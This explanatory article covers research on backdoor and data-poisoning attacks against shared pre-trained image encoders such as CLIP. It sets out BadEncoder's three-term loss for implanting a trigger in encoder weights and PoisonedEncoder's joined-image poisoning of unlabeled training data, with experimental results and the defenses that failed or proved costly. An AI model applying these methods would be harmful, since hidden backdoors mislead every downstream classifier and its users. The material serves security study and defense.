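# BadEncoder and PoisonedEncoder: attacks on pre-trained image encoders

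## Shared image encoders and the attacks known before August 2021

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a feature vector, a list of numbers that other programs can use in place of the picture. Similar pictures should get similar vectors, so a program learning to tell stop signs from speed limit signs needs far fewer labeled examples if it works from the vectors instead of raw pixels.

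Researchers at Duke University developed both attacks. In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) altered a finished encoder so that classifiers built on it would carry a hidden backdoor. In *PoisonedEncoder*, Liu, Jia and Gong (2022) instead planted images in the unlabeled data that someone else would use to train an encoder.

### Why one encoder serves many tasks

Training a good encoder is expensive. OpenAI trained CLIP, a paired image encoder and text encoder, on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) reported in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* that training one of the larger CLIP models took 18 days on 592 graphics processors. Few organizations can pay for that, and most don't need to, because OpenAI and Google release trained encoders that anyone can download.

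In the slides for their August 2022 conference talk, Liu and colleagues called the encoder the "operating system" of AI and an insecure encoder a "single point of failure". The comparison fits in at least one respect, because a fault in a shared encoder can reach every system built on it. A company that builds a traffic sign classifier may collect and check every labeled photograph itself and still inherit a fault from the encoder. So may a second company that uses the same encoder to check whether people are wearing face masks. The dependence on shared encoders has grown since then. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes such encoders as the foundation of modern large vision models and lists the same two ways to attack them, through malicious samples in the unlabeled data or through modified weights.

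### How an encoder learns without labels

Self-supervised learning trains models using signals from the data instead of human labels. Its most successful form for images has been contrastive learning. The standard example is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020).

SimCLR works through the training images in batches of N. It makes two random views of each image by cropping out a region, resizing it, distorting the colors and blurring the result, which gives 2N views. Two views of the same image form a positive pair, and two views of different images form a negative pair. The encoder turns each view into a feature vector. A small extra network, the projection head, turns that into a second vector, z, from which SimCLR computes its loss, the number that training tries to make small. For a positive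 pair of views i and j, the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and -1 when they point in opposite directions. The exponential, exp, makes every term positive. The temperature τ is a positive constant, and a smaller value makes the loss more sensitive to differences in similarity. The sum in the denominator runs over every view k in the batch except i, so it includes i's partner and 2(N-1) negatives.

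The fraction is the partner's share of the total. In a batch of two images, the sum has three terms. If all three similarities are equal, the fraction is one third and the loss is about 1.10. As the partner's similarity increases relative to the other two, the fraction rises toward 1 and the loss falls toward 0. SimCLR averages the loss over all positive pairs and adjusts the encoder and the projection head to reduce it. With 8,192 images in a batch, each positive pair has 16,382 negatives. After training, the developer discards the projection head and keeps the encoder.

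This formula treats two crops as a match because they came from the same picture, regardless of what they show, so whoever supplies the picture decides what gets matched. PoisonedEncoder later exploited random cropping for this reason. A network can also do well in contrastive training by taking shortcuts. Chen and colleagues suspected that crops of one picture share so much color that a network could match them by color alone, so they considered color distortion essential.

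### CLIP and the classifiers built on top

CLIP replaces the second view with a text. For a batch of N image-text pairs, the image encoder produces N vectors and the text encoder produces N more. Training raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² - N mismatched pairs. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs.

Developers can turn an encoder into a classifier for their own task, called a downstream classifier, in two ways. They usually run labeled images through the encoder and train a small classifier on the resulting vectors. The labeled set can be small. When Chen and colleagues adapted a SimCLR encoder with 1 percent of the labels in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the model's top five guesses included the correct class for 85.8 percent of test images.

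A zero-shot classifier needs no labeled images, but it does need a text encoder. The developer writes one sentence per class, such as "A photo of a dog", and the text encoder turns each sentence into a vector. The classifier then assigns a new image to the class whose sentence vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's vector. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2 percent accuracy on ImageNet this way, without using any of its 1.28 million labeled training images. The method performed much worse on specialized tasks, including classifying the German traffic signs that later became a common test for attacks.

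Either way, the classifier's input is the vector rather than the picture, so an attacker who can choose the vector can usually determine the classifier's output.

### Triggers, target inputs and two kinds of attacker

A backdoor is hidden behavior that makes a model give the attacker's answer whenever the input carries a trigger, such as a white square in one corner of the image. It works on any image, but someone has to add the trigger when the model is in use. In targeted data poisoning, the attacker instead picks a particular image in advance, called the target input, and adds training data that makes the model misclassify it. The image doesn't need to be altered, but the attack works only on images picked this way.

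The attackers also differ in what they can access. Jia and colleagues consider an attacker who has a finished encoder and can change its weights. This may be a dishonest provider, or an outsider who tampers with a clean public encoder and republishes it on a site such as GitHub. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the attack reaches only customers who get their encoder from an untrusted source. The attacker in Liu and colleagues' paper has no access to the encoder, does not know its design or training data, and posts images where a web crawler will find them. Liu and colleagues call this the more realistic threat. That seems right for customers who download only from well-known providers, since checking where an encoder came from does not protect them if the provider's own data was bad. However, this attacker gives up control over training.

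Researchers judge both kinds of attack by whether they work and whether they go unnoticed. For a backdoor, the attack success rate is the share of test images with the trigger that the classifier assigns to the target class, the class the attacker wants. For targeted poisoning, it is the share of target inputs that the classifier assigns to their target classes. The rate means little without a baseline from an untouched encoder, because a classifier that already favors the target class will seem to respond to the trigger.

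Researchers measure an attack's stealth by comparing two accuracies on ordinary test images. Clean accuracy is that of a classifier built on the untouched encoder. Accuracy under attack is that of a classifier built on the compromised encoder (called backdoored accuracy in BadEncoder and poisoned accuracy in PoisonedEncoder). If the two are close, a customer who tests the classifier in the normal way will see nothing wrong. Attacks through the training data are also described by their poisoning rate, which is the share of the training data made up of planted images.

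### Backdoors in classifiers, 2017 to 2019

Earlier work began with classifiers trained on labeled data. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, studied customers who pay an outside party to train a classifier or who download one. A dishonest trainer stamps a trigger on some training images, changes their labels and trains the classifier on them along with the unaltered images. The attack worked on handwritten digits when stamped images made up 10 percent of the training set. On US traffic signs, with a trigger the size of a Post-it note, the attacked model classified more than 90 percent of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs stayed within three percentage points of a model trained only on unaltered images.

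Gu and colleagues also tested what happens when a customer adapts such a classifier to a new task. They retrained the last layers of a backdoored US model on clean images of Swedish signs. The resulting model was 74.9 percent accurate on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6 percent accurate on signs with the trigger, while a model that had never been backdoored lost only 2.5 points to the same trigger. The backdoor had partly survived, making the Swedish classifier wrong more often without steering it toward one chosen class.

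Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, solved the steering problem with the Latent Backdoor Attack. The attacker starts from a "teacher" classifier that others will adapt into "student" classifiers. The attacker first retrains the teacher to recognize the target class, then designs a trigger and adjusts the weights until any image with the trigger produces the same internal features as a real image of that class. Finally, the attacker removes the class from the teacher's outputs, so tests of the teacher do not reveal the backdoor. The backdoor becomes active when a customer trains a student that includes the target class. In one of their examples, a public face recognition model contains a backdoor for Elon Musk, although it cannot yet recognize him, and the backdoor becomes active when Tesla trains a student with Musk's photographs.

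The attack by Yao and colleagues resembles BadEncoder in that it ties the trigger to features rather than to a label. But it needs labeled images from a task like the victim's, and it assumes that the customer leaves the early layers of the teacher model unchanged. Yao and colleagues found that retraining more layers disrupted the backdoor, though it might also reduce accuracy. When Jia and colleagues adapted the attack to a self-supervised encoder, its success rate was at most 24.16 percent on three datasets. But they used a single image of the target class, and Yao and colleagues had designed the attack for a set of them, so the comparison probably understates the attack's effectiveness.

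### Poisoned self-supervised training, May and June 2021

In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) extended backdoor attacks to training without labels. Because there were no labels to falsify, they pasted a trigger onto images of the target class. Their main experiment used ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They added the trigger to half the images of one class, about 650 images, which poisoned 0.5 percent of the training data. After self-supervised training, they fitted a simple classifier on clean labeled images, pasted the trigger onto the test images and counted how many from other classes were classified as the target class.

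The averages over ten trials were 461 for MoCo v2, 1,442 for BYOL and 830 for MSF, three training methods that, like SimCLR, match two views of an image. Clean encoders produced fewer than 25. With about 4,950 test images outside the target class, these counts correspond to success rates of roughly 9, 29 and 17 percent, so the attack had a real effect but was far from reliable. Two older methods that do not match views, one based on jigsaw puzzles and one on rotated images, were hardly affected. On the full ImageNet, the attack still worked with 0.1 percent of the images marked, which meant every image of one class. On ImageNet-100, it had almost no effect with 0.05 percent marked.

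In an early draft, Saha and colleagues blamed random cropping. They argued that if one view contains the trigger and the other does not, training will tie the trigger to the object. They later tested this by showing the trigger in only one view, and the count fell from 461 to 52. Their revised explanation is that a trigger is easy to match because it looks nearly the same in every view, and that it occurs only alongside the target class. This is the same kind of shortcut as the color matching that worried SimCLR's designers.

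Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attacked training on image-text pairs and needed to poison a far smaller share of the data. For targeted poisoning, they paired one image with several captions that described the wrong class. They varied the captions because training could match the image to a single caption by moving only the caption's vector. With three poisoned pairs among 3 million (0.0001 percent), a zero-shot classifier with 1,000 classes assigned the target image to the chosen class in 40 percent of trials. For a backdoor, they added a small checkerboard patch to many different images and paired them with captions of the target class. Poisoning 300 pairs among 3 million (0.01 percent) gave a success rate of about 50 percent.

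The rates of 0.5 and 0.01 percent correspond to 650 and 300 images, so the two attacks differ much less in image count than in percentage. The comparison is also uneven because an attacker can name the target class in a caption but not in an unlabeled image. Carlini and Terzis trained their own models with CLIP's method on 3 million and 15 million image-caption pairs. In CLIP's full training set, 0.01 percent would be 40,000 images, and their experiments do not settle whether an attacker would need that many.

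### Was BadEncoder the first?

Jia and colleagues released their paper on August 1, 2021 and called BadEncoder "the first backdoor attack to self-supervised learning". Taken literally, the claim is wrong, because Saha and colleagues had posted a paper with such attacks in May 2021, and Carlini and Terzis had posted another in June. Jia and colleagues cite Carlini and Terzis as concurrent work that applies only to image-text pairs. They do not cite the paper by Saha and colleagues, who also claimed to be first and later described both other papers as concurrent. "Concurrent" is a fair description of papers released two or three months apart. Later writers have not treated BadEncoder as the sole starting point. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), for example, credits Carlini and Terzis with the groundwork for much of what followed.

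A narrower claim to novelty does hold up. Saha and colleagues and Carlini and Terzis all planted data and left the training to someone else. Jia and colleagues directly changed the weights of a finished self-supervised image encoder, so that downstream classifiers would inherit a backdoor even if their developers used only clean data. The closest precedents each lack part of this attack. Yao and colleagues worked through a classifier and labeled data. Another group had backdoored pre-trained language models, not image encoders. In 2018, Yujie Ji and colleagues had modified an image feature extractor, but to make later classifiers misclassify one particular unmodified picture, without a trigger.

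## BadEncoder, 2021 to 2022: a backdoor placed in a finished encoder

In BadEncoder, the attacker retrains a working encoder so that any image with the trigger gets nearly the same feature vector as a real image of the target class, while other images keep roughly their original vectors. Jia and colleagues presented the attack at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2022, almost ten months after releasing the paper.

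### What the attacker needs

The attacker, whether a provider or a third party, starts with a clean encoder and full access to its weights. The attacker also needs a shadow dataset of unlabeled images and at least one reference input for each target class, such as a picture of a stop sign from the internet. A provider can use the original training data as the shadow dataset, but a third party may have to find a substitute.

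The attacker never sees the customer's labeled images and cannot interfere with the downstream classifier's training, but must guess what customers will build. To make a classifier output "stop sign", for example, the attacker must expect someone to build a traffic sign classifier that includes that class. Common and predictable tasks are therefore the most exposed.

Jia and colleagues limit the threat to encoders from untrusted sources. *10 Security and Privacy Problems in Large Foundation Models* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) accordingly lists using trusted sources as one way to prevent backdoors. A trusted source protects a customer only if the provider is honest and the downloaded copy is the one the provider released.

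### The three loss terms

Jia and colleagues expressed the attack as a loss with three terms. The formulas are simplest for one target class and one reference input, the case Gong (2023) used to explain the method in *Big Security Issues of Big Foundation Models*. Let f be the clean encoder, f′ the altered one, r the reference input, D the shadow dataset and s cosine similarity. For an image x in D, x ⊕ e is the same image with the trigger e added.

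$$L_0 = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} s\big(f'(x \oplus e),\, f'(r)\big)$$

$$L_1 = -\,s\big(f'(r),\, f(r)\big)$$

$$L_2 = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} s\big(f'(x),\, f(x)\big)$$

The attacker looks for the encoder f′ that minimizes

$$L = L_0 + \lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2$$

where the weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the last two terms. Jia and colleagues usually set both to 1.

L₀ creates the backdoor. It decreases as the encoder's vectors for images with the trigger become more similar to its vector for the reference input. L₁ keeps the reference input's vector close to the one the clean encoder produced, because if the classifier no longer labels the reference input a stop sign, it will not label the triggered images stop signs either. L₂ does the same for ordinary images, so that the classifier stays accurate and the customer notices nothing.

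Suppose both weights are 1 and the altered encoder begins as an exact copy of the clean one. Every vector then matches its original, so L₁ and L₂ are both -1. If triggered images have an average similarity of 0.10 to the reference input, L₀ is -0.10 and the total is -2.10. If retraining raises that similarity to 0.98 and leaves L₁ and L₂ unchanged, the total falls to -2.98, close to the minimum of -3.

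The attacker needs L₂ because an encoder could also bring triggered images close to the reference input by giving every picture the reference input's old vector, which would make the encoder useless. In the same example, L₀ and L₁ would then both be -1. But if ordinary images originally had a similarity of 0.10 to the reference input, L₂ would be only -0.10, and the total would be -2.10, no better than at the start.

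Jia and colleagues found f′ using gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. They repeatedly computed the loss on a small batch of shadow images and changed the weights slightly in the direction that reduced it. They kept the trigger fixed. An attacker could also adjust its position and colors during training, but a plain white square worked well enough that they left this for later work.

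The customer then trains a classifier on clean labeled images and their vectors. The classifier learns which vectors belong to stop signs, normally including the reference input's vector. Because the encoder gives triggered images vectors similar to that one, the classifier also labels them as stop signs, even though its training images contained no triggers.

### Experiments on CIFAR10 and STL10

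Jia and colleagues first attacked encoders they had trained themselves with SimCLR on CIFAR10 or STL10, two sets of animal and vehicle pictures with ten classes each. The downstream tasks also included GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes, and SVHN, a set of digits from photographs of house numbers. All images were 32 by 32 pixels, and the trigger was a white 10 by 10 square in the bottom right corner, covering 9.8 percent of the image.

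| Encoder trained on | Downstream task | Success rate, clean encoder (%) | Success rate, attacked encoder (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | GTSRB | 2.79 | 98.64 | 81.84 | 82.27 |
| CIFAR10 | SVHN | 37.53 | 99.14 | 58.50 | 69.32 |
| CIFAR10 | STL10 | 10.38 | 99.73 | 76.14 | 76.18 |
| STL10 | GTSRB | 1.67 | 95.04 | 76.12 | 76.63 |
| STL10 | SVHN | 46.11 | 97.64 | 55.35 | 65.59 |
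| STL10 | CIFAR10 | 12.30 | 98.51 | 86.77 | 86.55 |

The attack succeeded on 95 to 99.7 percent of triggered images. The SVHN baselines are high because the target class, the digit one, is the most common in that dataset, so the attack added only about 52 to 62 points there to reach 98 or 99 percent.

Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed outside SVHN. On tasks that the attacker had not targeted, it fell by at most 0.67 points. On SVHN, it rose by 8.5 to 10.8 points. Jia and colleagues suspect that the extra training produced better features for SVHN's noisy images, many of which contain distracting digits. The gain shows that the attack changed more than the response to the trigger. L₂ keeps vectors close to their original values only for images in the shadow dataset, which contained no house numbers.

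The attack worked even when the shadow dataset did not resemble the encoder's training data, so keeping that data secret is not much of a defense. When Jia and colleagues used 10,000 photographs of food as the shadow dataset for the encoder trained on CIFAR10, the attack succeeded 98.15 percent of the time on STL10, 93.27 percent on GTSRB and 84.80 percent on SVHN. With 10,000 of the original training images, the success rate was at least 98 percent on each.

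One encoder can also carry several backdoors. When three squares of different colors and positions each targeted a different class in STL10, all three success rates exceeded 99.7 percent. When the three squares targeted three different tasks, the rates were 93.35 percent on GTSRB and 100 percent on SVHN and STL10. Jia and colleagues also varied settings that the customer chooses (the downstream classifier's size, training length and learning rate), and the success rate never fell below 93.96 percent.

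### Removing loss terms and changing the reference input

Jia and colleagues removed the three terms one at a time to check whether the attack needed all of them. They used the encoder trained on CIFAR10, with STL10 as the downstream task and "truck" as the target class.

| Term removed | Accuracy under attack (%) | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.18 | 99.73 |
| L₀ | 76.48 | 9.48 |
| L₁ | 75.85 | 59.15 |
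| L₂ | 50.08 | 9.09 |

Without L₀, the attack's success rate was about the same as for a clean encoder. Without L₁, the attack still worked more than half the time, so the reference input can keep its class even when no term directly keeps its vector from changing. Removing L₂, the term meant to preserve accuracy, cut accuracy by 26 points, and the damaged classifier no longer recognized the reference input as a truck. The triggered images presumably still resembled the reference input, but the classifier no longer gave them the label the attacker wanted.

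The choice of reference input mattered just as much. Jia and colleagues tried three photographs of trucks from the internet, one at a time, and got success rates of 99.73, 11.64 and 0.23 percent. The downstream classifier recognized the first truck and misclassified the other two. The 0.23 percent rate is far below the roughly 10 percent that a clean encoder gives, which suggests that the trigger worked but made the classifier assign nearly every image, including real trucks, to some other class.

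This is a problem for the attacker, who cannot see the customer's classifier and so cannot check which photographs it will recognize. It also qualifies the main results, because Jia and colleagues assumed by default that the classifier recognized the single reference input. An attacker with one randomly chosen photograph would do worse on average, but can easily fix this by using several. With all three trucks as reference inputs, the success rate was 99.24 percent, and Jia and colleagues concluded that one recognized photograph in the set is enough.

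### Google's encoder and CLIP

Jia and colleagues then attacked two encoders that other organizations had released, including one that Google had trained on ImageNet. Against Google's encoder, they used 1 percent of ImageNet's training images as the shadow dataset and reached success rates of 98.93 percent on GTSRB, 99.99 percent on STL10 and 99.93 percent on SVHN. Accuracy did not fall on any of the three tasks.

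The other was CLIP. OpenAI had not released CLIP's training data, so Jia and colleagues used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10 as the shadow dataset. The trigger was a white square of 50 by 50 pixels, which covered about 5 percent of each 224 by 224 image. They altered only the image encoder, not the text encoder.

L₂ matters even more for a zero-shot classifier. The text encoder's sentence vectors don't change, so the altered image encoder has to give ordinary images the same vectors as before, or the classifier will stop working. A zero-shot classifier can't adapt to small shifts in the image vectors the way a customer's newly trained classifier can.

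| Classifier | Task | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Success rate, clean CLIP (%) | Success rate, attacked CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | GTSRB | 82.36 | 82.14 | 5.37 | 99.33 |
| Trained | STL10 | 97.09 | 96.69 | 10.00 | 99.81 |
| Trained | SVHN | 70.60 | 70.27 | 20.79 | 99.99 |
| Zero-shot | GTSRB | 29.83 | 29.84 | 1.96 | 99.82 |
| Zero-shot | STL10 | 94.60 | 92.80 | 10.08 | 99.96 |
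| Zero-shot | SVHN | 11.73 | 11.16 | 53.55 | 100.00 |

For trained classifiers, attack success rates exceeded 99 percent on all three tasks and accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points, even though the shadow dataset was tiny compared with CLIP's 400 million training pairs.

The zero-shot results are weaker than they look. On SVHN, the clean classifier was right 11.73 percent of the time, barely better than guessing among ten digits. With a white square added to the images, untouched CLIP already classified 53.55 percent of them as "zero", the target class. The 100 percent success rate therefore comes from a classifier that did not work and was already biased toward the target class on images with the square. The GTSRB classifier did much better than chance, but it was still wrong 70 percent of the time, too inaccurate for practical use, even after Jia and colleagues had reworded the sentences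 to improve it.

STL10 was the only zero-shot task on which the classifier was useful before the attack. The backdoor worked on 99.96 percent of triggered images there, but the error rate on images without the trigger rose by a third, from 5.4 to 7.2 percent. A customer could notice this by testing the altered copy against the original CLIP, but probably not by testing the altered copy alone.

*BadCLIP* (2023), a paper on a later attack on CLIP, criticizes BadEncoder for retraining the whole model and needing a lot of additional data. The objection about data seems overstated, because BadEncoder worked on CLIP with 50,000 public images and on a smaller encoder with 10,000 pictures of food.

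### Three defenses that Jia and colleagues tested

Jia and colleagues tried three existing defenses against backdoors in classifiers. The first was Neural Cleanse (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), which searches, for each class, for a pattern that makes the classifier choose that class. If the classifier has a backdoor, the pattern for one class should be unusually small. Neural Cleanse measures how unusual that pattern is with an anomaly index and reports a backdoor when the index exceeds 2.

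The indices for three backdoored classifiers were 1.940 on GTSRB, 1.340 on SVHN and 1.251 on STL10, so Neural Cleanse missed all of them, although GTSRB came close to the threshold. Trigger size may be part of the reason. The trigger was a large square, covering almost a tenth of the picture, and *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) lists Neural Cleanse among the methods that cannot handle large triggers.

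Xu and colleagues' own detector, MNTD, is a classifier that predicts whether another classifier has a backdoor. The defender trains many small models, some clean and some with a wide variety of backdoors, and records their outputs on a set of test inputs. The defender also trains a meta-classifier to use these outputs to tell the two groups apart, adjusting the test inputs during training to make the differences clearer. Xu and colleagues reported an average AUC of 97 percent on ordinary backdoored models. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 50 percent is chance.

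Jia and colleagues applied MNTD to ten clean and ten backdoored downstream classifiers. They trained 50 meta-classifiers, and the average accuracy was 0.50 with no variation, which is what a detector scores if it labels all 20 models the same way. They suspect that MNTD failed because BadEncoder does not change how the downstream classifier is trained. An accuracy of 0.50 is not directly comparable with an AUC of 97 percent, because accuracy depends on the threshold for classifying a model as backdoored. A detector can rank models well and still score 0.50 if that threshold is in the wrong place.

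They also adapted MNTD to inspect encoders directly. The defender had a considerable advantage, because the 200 backdoored encoders used to train the detector were made with BadEncoder itself, but had only 2 percent of the pre-training data, or 1,000 images, with which to train the example encoders. Average accuracy was 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.17. The test included only three clean and three backdoored encoders, so each meta-classifier's accuracy could vary only in steps of one sixth. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that more training examples might help, since Xu and colleagues had used up to 2,048 models of each kind. This version of MNTD did not work well in the experiment, but the experiment is too small to show that such encoders are hard to detect. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) later built a detector specifically for encoders in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*.

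The last defense, *PatchGuard* (2020), limits the influence of any small patch on a classifier's answer, without looking for a backdoor. It uses networks in which each local feature depends on only a small part of the picture, so a patch can corrupt only the features near it. For each class, the method finds the region with the most evidence for that class, masks it and adds up the remaining evidence. For some images, it can prove that no patch up to a given size, anywhere in the picture, will change a correct answer. The certified accuracy is the share of test images with such a proof.

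PatchGuard reduced BadEncoder's success rate from above 98 percent to 56.34 percent on GTSRB, 59.89 percent on SVHN and 46.46 percent on STL10. PatchGuard's certified accuracy was 0 on all three tasks, meaning it could not guarantee a correct answer for any test image.

Jia and colleagues think the guarantee is too pessimistic for this attack, because it allows for a different patch on every image, while a backdoor uses the same one. Patch size probably matters too. *PatchGuard* reports a certified accuracy of 57.7 percent on CIFAR10 for patches covering 2.4 percent of the pixels, and BadEncoder's trigger is about four times that size. In the version with this result, each local feature comes from a band four pixels wide. A patch 5 pixels wide can touch 8 of the 32 bands, and BadEncoder's trigger, at 10 pixels wide, can touch 13. The proof must allow for losing the corrupted bands and an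 equally large masked region. For the trigger, that could be 26 of the 32 bands, which would leave very little evidence for the correct class.

### The visible square and the fixed encoder

BadEncoder's trigger is easy to see. In a test reported in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2025), five people who had learned about triggers beforehand judged whether images were clean or carried one. They mistook only 4.0 percent of the images with BadEncoder's patch for clean ones. An unsuspecting person might miss more, and many automated systems process images that nobody looks at.

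Jia and colleagues call the white square physically realizable, but they added it to image files, always in the same corner. A sticker on a real stop sign would change position and size in the frame as a car approached. Gu and colleagues had shown that a small sticker-like trigger could work on traffic signs in a backdoored classifier, but the BadEncoder experiments do not show this for an encoder.

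All the downstream classifiers in these experiments also used the attacker's altered encoder unchanged. Customers with enough labeled data often train the encoder further, which changes the weights that hold the backdoor. Yao and colleagues had already found that retraining more layers disrupted their Latent Backdoor Attack. The success rates above 99 percent therefore apply to customers who keep the encoder fixed, as people with few labeled images or little computing power tend to do.

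## PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder, 2022 to 2024: planting images in the training data

BadEncoder requires the attacker to alter a finished encoder. In PoisonedEncoder, which Liu and colleagues released in May 2022, the attacker only posts images online and waits for a developer's web crawler to collect them.

### What the attacker knows

The attacker wants a downstream classifier to assign a target input, such as a photograph of a stop sign, to a target class, such as "50 mi/h". The attacker needs some reference inputs of that class, but doesn't have to know the other training data, the network or the training settings.

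Liu and colleagues consider this realistic because developers gather unlabeled images in bulk from social media and search engines, where anyone can post. The planted images are also inconspicuous. Each is two pictures joined together, and Liu and colleagues found similar combinations among ordinary Google search results.

As in BadEncoder, the attacker still has to guess that someone will build a classifier with the target class. The target input must also reach that classifier, which is easy if the attacker can upload the file. It is harder with a stop sign, because a car's camera takes a new photograph every time, and the success rate measures only results on the picture chosen in advance.

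### A problem with two levels

Ideally, the attacker would find the planted images that bring the target input's vector as close as possible to those of the reference inputs. For one target input t and a set R of reference inputs, Liu and colleagues wrote this as

$$\max_{P}\ \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} s\big(f_{\theta^*}(t),\, f_{\theta^*}(r)\big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ L_{CL}(C \cup P;\, \theta)$$

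Here P is the set of planted images, C is the rest of the training data, s is cosine similarity and f_θ is the encoder with weights θ. In the second line, the developer minimizes the contrastive loss L_CL on all the images, which gives the weights θ*. In the first line, the attacker chooses P so that the encoder with those weights gives t a feature vector similar to those of the reference inputs. An attacker with several target inputs averages the similarity over all the pairs.

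The attacker can influence the weights only through the developer's training, which makes the problem very hard to solve directly. To use gradient descent, the attacker would need to know how a small change to one planted pixel affects the final weights. Even scoring one candidate set of planted images would require training an encoder from start to finish, which the attacker cannot do accurately without the clean data, the architecture or the developer's exact loss.

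### Joining two pictures

Liu and colleagues instead used a simple rule of placing the target input and a reference input in one image, side by side or one above the other, in either order. When one random crop of this image shows the target input and the other shows the reference input, the developer's own contrastive training makes the two inputs' vectors more similar.

Suppose the combined image is a square with sides of length 1, the target input fills the left half, and each crop is a square with sides of 0.3. A crop's left edge can fall anywhere from 0 to 0.7, and the crop lies wholly in the left half if that edge falls between 0 and 0.2, which has a probability of 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. The probability is the same for the right half, so the two crops land in opposite halves with a probability of 2 × (0.2/0.7)², or about 16 percent.

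Most crops are larger than this. A side of 0.3 covers only 9 percent of the image, while crops in Liu and colleagues' experiments could cover anything from 8 to 100 percent. With sides of 0.4, the probability of a clean split, with one crop entirely in each half, falls below 6 percent, and a crop wider than half the image cannot fit in either half. If crops are square and all areas in the range are equally likely, only about 0.2 percent of pairs split cleanly. With 500 planted images, that is roughly one clean split in each pass through the data, so much of the attack's effect probably comes from crops that show mostly one picture and a little of the other.

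### Results at a 1 percent poisoning rate

In the experiments below, Liu and colleagues trained encoders with SimCLR on CIFAR10. They used 50 reference inputs and a poisoning rate of 1 percent, or 500 images. Facemask is a face mask recognition task, and EuroSAT consists of satellite images.

| Downstream task | Success rate | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 0.8 | 0.718 | 0.715 |
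| Facemask | 0.9 | 0.947 | 0.937 |
| EuroSAT | 0.5 | 0.815 | 0.797 |

Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.3 to 1.8 points, too little for a customer to notice without a clean encoder for comparison.

The success rates are much less precise than BadEncoder's because each comes from only ten trials with one target input. A rate of 0.8 means the attack worked 8 times out of 10, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.49 to 0.94. For EuroSAT's 0.5, the interval is about 0.24 to 0.76, so the experiment does not establish that the attack works better on STL10 than on EuroSAT. Ordinary errors probably don't explain the successes, because classifiers built on clean encoders were wrong on only 5 to 28 percent of test images, and only some of those errors would have favored the target class.

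PoisonedEncoder had success rates from 0.4 to 1.0 across six settings and outperformed two earlier poisoning attacks. The first, *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, 2020), altered training images almost imperceptibly so that they pushed a classifier's weights toward misclassifying the target. It worked on classifiers trained from scratch on the full ImageNet but was designed for labeled data. The second, Interpolation Consistency Poisoning (ICP), from *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021), applies to training that combines some labeled images with many unlabeled ones. The attacker inserts a series of unlabeled images that gradually change from a correctly labeled example into the target input, and training spreads the label from each image to the next.

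Neither attack suits contrastive learning, which has no labels to spread. SimCLR would even push the images in ICP's series apart, because it treats each one as a different picture. The comparison therefore shows that attacks designed for other kinds of training transfer poorly, but not how close PoisonedEncoder comes to the best possible attack.

When Liu and colleagues used the full ImageNet as the training data, the success rate was 0.7. A poisoning rate of 1 percent there means nearly 13,000 planted images. They did not test image-text training. At the same rate, an attack on CLIP's training data would take 4 million images, a far larger share than Carlini and Terzis needed when they could put the target class in a caption. Liu and colleagues also took the reference inputs from the downstream task's test data. These inputs probably resemble the customer's training images more closely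 than pictures from a web search would.

### Five defenses and what they cost

Liu and colleagues tested one defense before training, three during training and one afterward. Without a defense, the attack's success rate was 0.8 and the accuracy was 0.715.

PoisonedEncoder tests whether clustering, which groups similar images together, can detect the planted images before training, and finds it ineffective. The paper's conference talk also discusses checking for duplicates. One target input, 50 reference inputs and four arrangements give only 200 different combined images, so a set of 500 must contain repeats. An attacker can avoid repeats by collecting more reference inputs.

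All three defenses applied during training reduced the attack's success rate, but they also reduced accuracy. Early stopping ends training before the encoder has fully learned from either the planted images or the rest of the data. Bagging trains several encoders on random samples of the data and takes a majority vote among the resulting classifiers, so a few planted images can affect only some of the votes. It cut the success rate to 0 and accuracy to 0.431. Training without random cropping, the step that the attack exploits, cut the success rate to 0.1 and accuracy to 0.391. Few developers would accept either of these last two defenses, because the classifier would be wrong more than half the time.

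The last defense was to train the finished encoder for extra rounds on clean images. This reduced the attack's success without reducing accuracy, but someone has to collect a large set of clean images by hand. Developers use unlabeled web data largely to avoid this work.

### CorruptEncoder and the placement of the trigger

PoisonedEncoder can also create a backdoor if the attacker joins the reference inputs to a trigger instead of a target input, a variant for which Liu and colleagues reported a success rate of 96.54 percent. The variant did less well on larger and more varied images when Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) compared it with their new attack, CorruptEncoder, in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*. The three researchers who wrote PoisonedEncoder all worked on this paper, which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2024.

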